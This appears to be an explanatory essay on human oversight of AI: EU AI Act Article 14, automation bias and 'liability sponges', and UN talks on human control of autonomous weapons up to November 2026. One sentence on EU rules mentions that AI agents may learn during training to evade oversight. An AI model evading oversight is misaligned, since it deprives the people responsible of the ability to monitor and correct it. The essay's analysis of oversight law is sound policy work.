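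He also recommends redundancy, or backups, which he says the theory of meaningful human control had left out. Suppose a driver and a remote supervisor each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one fault in a hundred will get past both of them. But if both rely on the same camera and it fails, the supervisor may add no protection.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

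Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a toy or lift, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act does not apply to purely military systems.

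The company that provides a system must either build in the means of oversight or specify what the organisation using it has to do. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, points out that a written procedure telling someone to check the output is not enough, because the system must make the check possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

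- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Understanding the system, being aware of bias and interpreting output correctly belong to the epistemic condition for control, while overriding and stopping the system belong to the causal condition. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

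The hiring software would be high-risk, so its provider would have to give the manager a way to interpret a score and to restore a rejected applicant. But Article 14 mainly ensures that she can do these things, not that she will. Warning her about automation bias might also be less effective than lawmakers hope, since Skitka's explanations did not help students notice what the machine had failed to announce. The manager could miss a good applicant in the same way, because the software would not alert her that someone was missing from her list.

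The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these rules. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Companies also need technical standards that explain how to comply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard covering human oversight was still a working draft early in 2026, and that the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. There was also no official guidance on AI agents, which may learn during training to evade oversight.

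*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how authorities could check compliance, including by testing empirically how well oversight works. For the hiring software, testers could plant strong applications that the software wrongly rejects and count how many the manager restores. This would reveal more about her oversight than checking that her screen has an override button.

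In a chapter summarised by Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink examines what "effective" oversight means. She groups the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. The environment matters because even a well-trained manager with full authority can't check 300 interviews in an afternoon. Fink warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. An overseer who lacks any of the three may become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the legal blame for a system she could not correct, much like the operator in a moral crumple zone.

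Whether this would count as a failure of Article 14 depends on what oversight is for. The article's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a liability sponge does nothing to reduce them. But people also hope that oversight will provide someone to hold accountable. *Better together*, a paper on fairness in the Act, identifies this hope along with the hopes that human overseers will correct bias and errors and bring empathy to individual cases. It concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. A company that only wanted someone to blame could easily find an overseer, so regulators need to check that the overseer can also prevent harm.

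### One name for different things

Robbins argues that people use "meaningful human control" without seeing how many different things it can mean. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary of his article by CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, lists the questions he separates. These include which humans matter in a particular setting, whether their control must itself be meaningful, whether people must keep control over the things that are meaningful in life, and whether the control has to be human in style. The others are whether designers, operators, governments and the people a system affects each have the control they need, and whether a person controls the system's training data, its inputs or its outputs.

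The proposals for design and use differ in focus. Amoroso and Tamburrini are mainly concerned with who selects a target. The evaluation cascade measures whether somebody understands a car and accepts responsibility for it. Article 14 concerns an overseer's ability to reduce risks. For the hiring software alone, "human control" could mean that the manager can override a score, that engineers chose the training interviews carefully, or that applicants can decide how to present themselves. Because the term can mean any of these, an employer who provides only one could be credited with all three.

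Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in reply that different uses need different standards, because any single formula for weapons will be too permissive or too strict. They criticise the Dutch government's approach, which located control in the planning of an attack. This may work for a fixed target but not for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians. But requiring a human to choose every target would rule out missile shields that few people object to. They therefore let the required level of human control vary, but insist that a human must always be able to prevent unlawful harm, answer for the attack, and make the moral decision.

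*Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), a set of slides, presents an alternative approach, which is to set general criteria that control over any weapon must meet. One stated advantage is that people could then treat the ethics of autonomous weapons as continuous with the ethics of other weapons. The two approaches overlap, because the three human roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini insist on are also general criteria. Their levels and rules are a way of meeting those criteria with a particular weapon.

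The reply is a good defence of having a family of standards, but it does not fully answer Robbins, because the same machine can meet one standard and fail another that has a different purpose. Suppose an engineer understands a driverless car perfectly and accepts responsibility for it, but nobody can stop the car once it sets off. The car might score 5 out of 5 on the evaluation cascade and still fail a stop-button requirement like Article 14's. Another car might have an excellent stop button but a driver who doesn't understand when to press it. The manufacturer of either car could claim that it was under meaningful human control, and a buyer would have to ask who controls what, and for what purpose, to understand the claim.

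## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

States have accepted by consensus that the lawful use of lethal autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgement". They have not agreed on a binding treaty, or on whether a person must still be able to affect a weapon after launching it. Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Any party can block a decision, so every phrase has to be acceptable both to governments that want new limits and to those developing the weapons.

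### Principles and votes

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Another is that interaction between people and machines should keep the use of a weapon lawful, though it may take different forms at different stages of the weapon's life. Neither principle requires that people be able to recall a weapon after releasing it.

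No single state can block a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions do not bind states. Human Rights Watch reported that the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York but did not start treaty negotiations, which a few states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed.

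In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Committee totals can differ from the final ones. In 2023, 164 states backed an earlier resolution at the same stage, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Israel abstained that year, and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Their votes in 2026 may reflect the stronger demand rather than a change of mind, because the 2023 resolution mainly asked for states' views and a report.

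In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine opponents.

### Meaningful control or appropriate judgement

As Article 36 first used the phrase, "meaningful human control" would commit a state to a new human judgement for each attack, made by people with adequate information about the weapon and the target. This fits the view that a person in control must understand a system and be able to steer it. Article 36 has since put less weight on the phrase itself. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told the UN talks that this and competing phrases would be an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific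 rules to give it substance.

The American directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 version also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive binds only the Defense Department, which can revise it and has orders to do so.

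The American phrase refers to judgement, which is an exercise of evaluative agency, but not control. A commander could satisfy it entirely through her choices before launch, so the phrase is closest to Wood's position. A state that adopted it would have to consider how much judgement each weapon needs, but could defend almost any answer.

### The UN expert group's draft

In 2023 the CCW's parties told their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. A draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it:

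- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission's parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission;
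- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Much of this list resembles the advance limits that Wood recommends. His anti-tank weapon cannot be recalled, but it switches itself off after an hour, so it would meet the deactivation requirement. Miller would still prohibit it because he wants every weapon to have an override. The list contains no numbers, so a commander could not use it to tell whether an hour is too long.

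Shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, its chair explained the definition of the weapons, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on whether a system can identify, select and engage targets by itself, not on its intended purpose. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a class, such as tanks, even if a person chose the class. The chair contrasted this with an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar distinction when they count missiles that divide a chosen line of tanks among themselves as under close human control.

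### Why the order of the words mattered

During the group's last session, the chair reversed the order of the central phrase to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows that the delegates were arguing about substance as well as style.

Israel welcomed the change because people could easily read the old order as requiring ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Its delegate said people may exercise judgement through a weapon's design and settings, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain also supported the change. It regarded human control mechanisms as only one part of a broader set of controls, and thought it critical that humans make the judgements the law requires.

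Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Its delegate argued that only people would set the area, the time limit and the target profile. This is true, but a timer still limits a weapon when nobody is paying attention, and the British approach describes such a limit more naturally. That approach fits the tracking condition, which a system can meet partly through its design and surroundings, but it leaves out the tracing condition.

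The delegates disagreed more sharply over the next sentence, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would be lawful. Norway read this as suggesting that one judgement before activation is always enough. Its delegate pointed out that the law also requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway wanted the text to say that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgements.

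Singapore objected to a similar Irish proposal, saying that such a capacity seemed to mean constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. This answers Singapore's objection if the law requires no fresh judgement in those few seconds. Norway's requirement would still make a large difference to a weapon searching for tanks near a village, since a commander who learned that a crew had surrendered would need some way to stop the weapon.

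Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander might meet the requirement by determining in good faith that a weapon will behave lawfully, regardless of whether she can restrain it later. Norway and Pakistan were in effect defending the causal condition for control.

Israel thought even the chair's version went too far, because it might require a human determination for each use. Its delegate said that the law of war contains no such requirement, and that the paragraph should focus on the lawful outcome rather than on how people reach it. This is close to the view that a system's good behaviour matters more than anyone's control over it.

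The delegates also disagreed about how firmly the listed measures should apply. Israel wanted the text to say that control "can include, where appropriate" these measures, while Pakistan did not want states to pick which ones to follow. Norway praised the chair's opening sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording made agreement easier, but it would also let a state leave out one of the measures and still claim to have followed the text.

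### What the September report kept

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, the chair told diplomats that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict". His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that this language creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

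Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes several late cuts to the talks' report as regrettable and attributes them partly to Russia and the United States. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These qualities help a commander know what her weapon will do, so removing the references weakens the epistemic side of control. Some of that side remains, because the chair said the report still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

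The report also omits the December draft's reference to ethical considerations. A person who judges only whether an attack is lawful does not use the freedom to show mercy that Leveringhaus and others value. The report therefore protects a narrower form of evaluative agency than the draft did.

Human Rights Watch adds that the text now covers only international humanitarian law, not all international law. That may overstate the loss. Norway said during the talks that similar American wording would still cover human rights law wherever it applies in armed conflict.

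### The case for a treaty

Africanews reports that about 100 countries had backed regulation by November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 had expressly supported moving to negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks existing law already requires people to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, but it wants a treaty to add new rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might also adopt them, and armed groups might acquire them.

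Another rule would restrict autonomous weapons to things that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank remains military in character. The rule would leave machines with classifications that depend less on circumstances, which is roughly the division of labour Robbins wants. It would not be enough on its own, because there may be civilians near a tank when a weapon strikes it.

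Other supporters stress accountability and clarity. Panama's delegate said that human control is needed to decide who is legally responsible when a weapon's use violates the law. Austria's delegate warned that, without agreed rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) want limits before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

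### The case against

Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said that international law already applies in full, and that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could significantly reduce harm. He called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. Israel also considers existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. It regards human judgement and control as possible ways to obey the law, not as separate legal duties.

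Other delegates said the United States accepted that people should give effect to their judgements, but thought they could do so indirectly, including through measures taken before using the weapon. Israel's delegate said Israel and the United States agreed that the listed measures were not requirements for every situation. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Russia, the United States and other leading developers have a simpler motive, which is that they want more freedom to build such weapons.

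Russia's claim about reducing harm is a version of the outcome objection, and opponents of autonomous weapons cannot dismiss it. The UN General Assembly recognised in its 2025 resolution that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances. But that possibility is a better argument for allowing weapons that pass demanding tests than for having no new rules. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, for example, would allow a missile shield.

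The September debate made it harder to accept that existing law is sufficient. Norway and Israel agree that the law of war applies, but Norway thinks it can require people to reassess an attack under way, while Israel denies that it requires a human determination at all. A treaty could settle that question, but only if states agreed on wording that did not allow both readings.

### The November 2026 conference

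The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their review conference, held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and diplomats reached a compromise only after talking through the last night.

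On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will develop it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But it commits no state to binding rules, so a government could take part until 2028 and then accept no more than a political declaration.

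Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and said they must find a way to deliver what 163 states had called for in October.

Supporters could try to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. No single state could then veto the text, and the treaty could require that a person be able to stop an attack after launch. But Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and Israel could stay out and keep deciding for themselves how much human control their weapons need.
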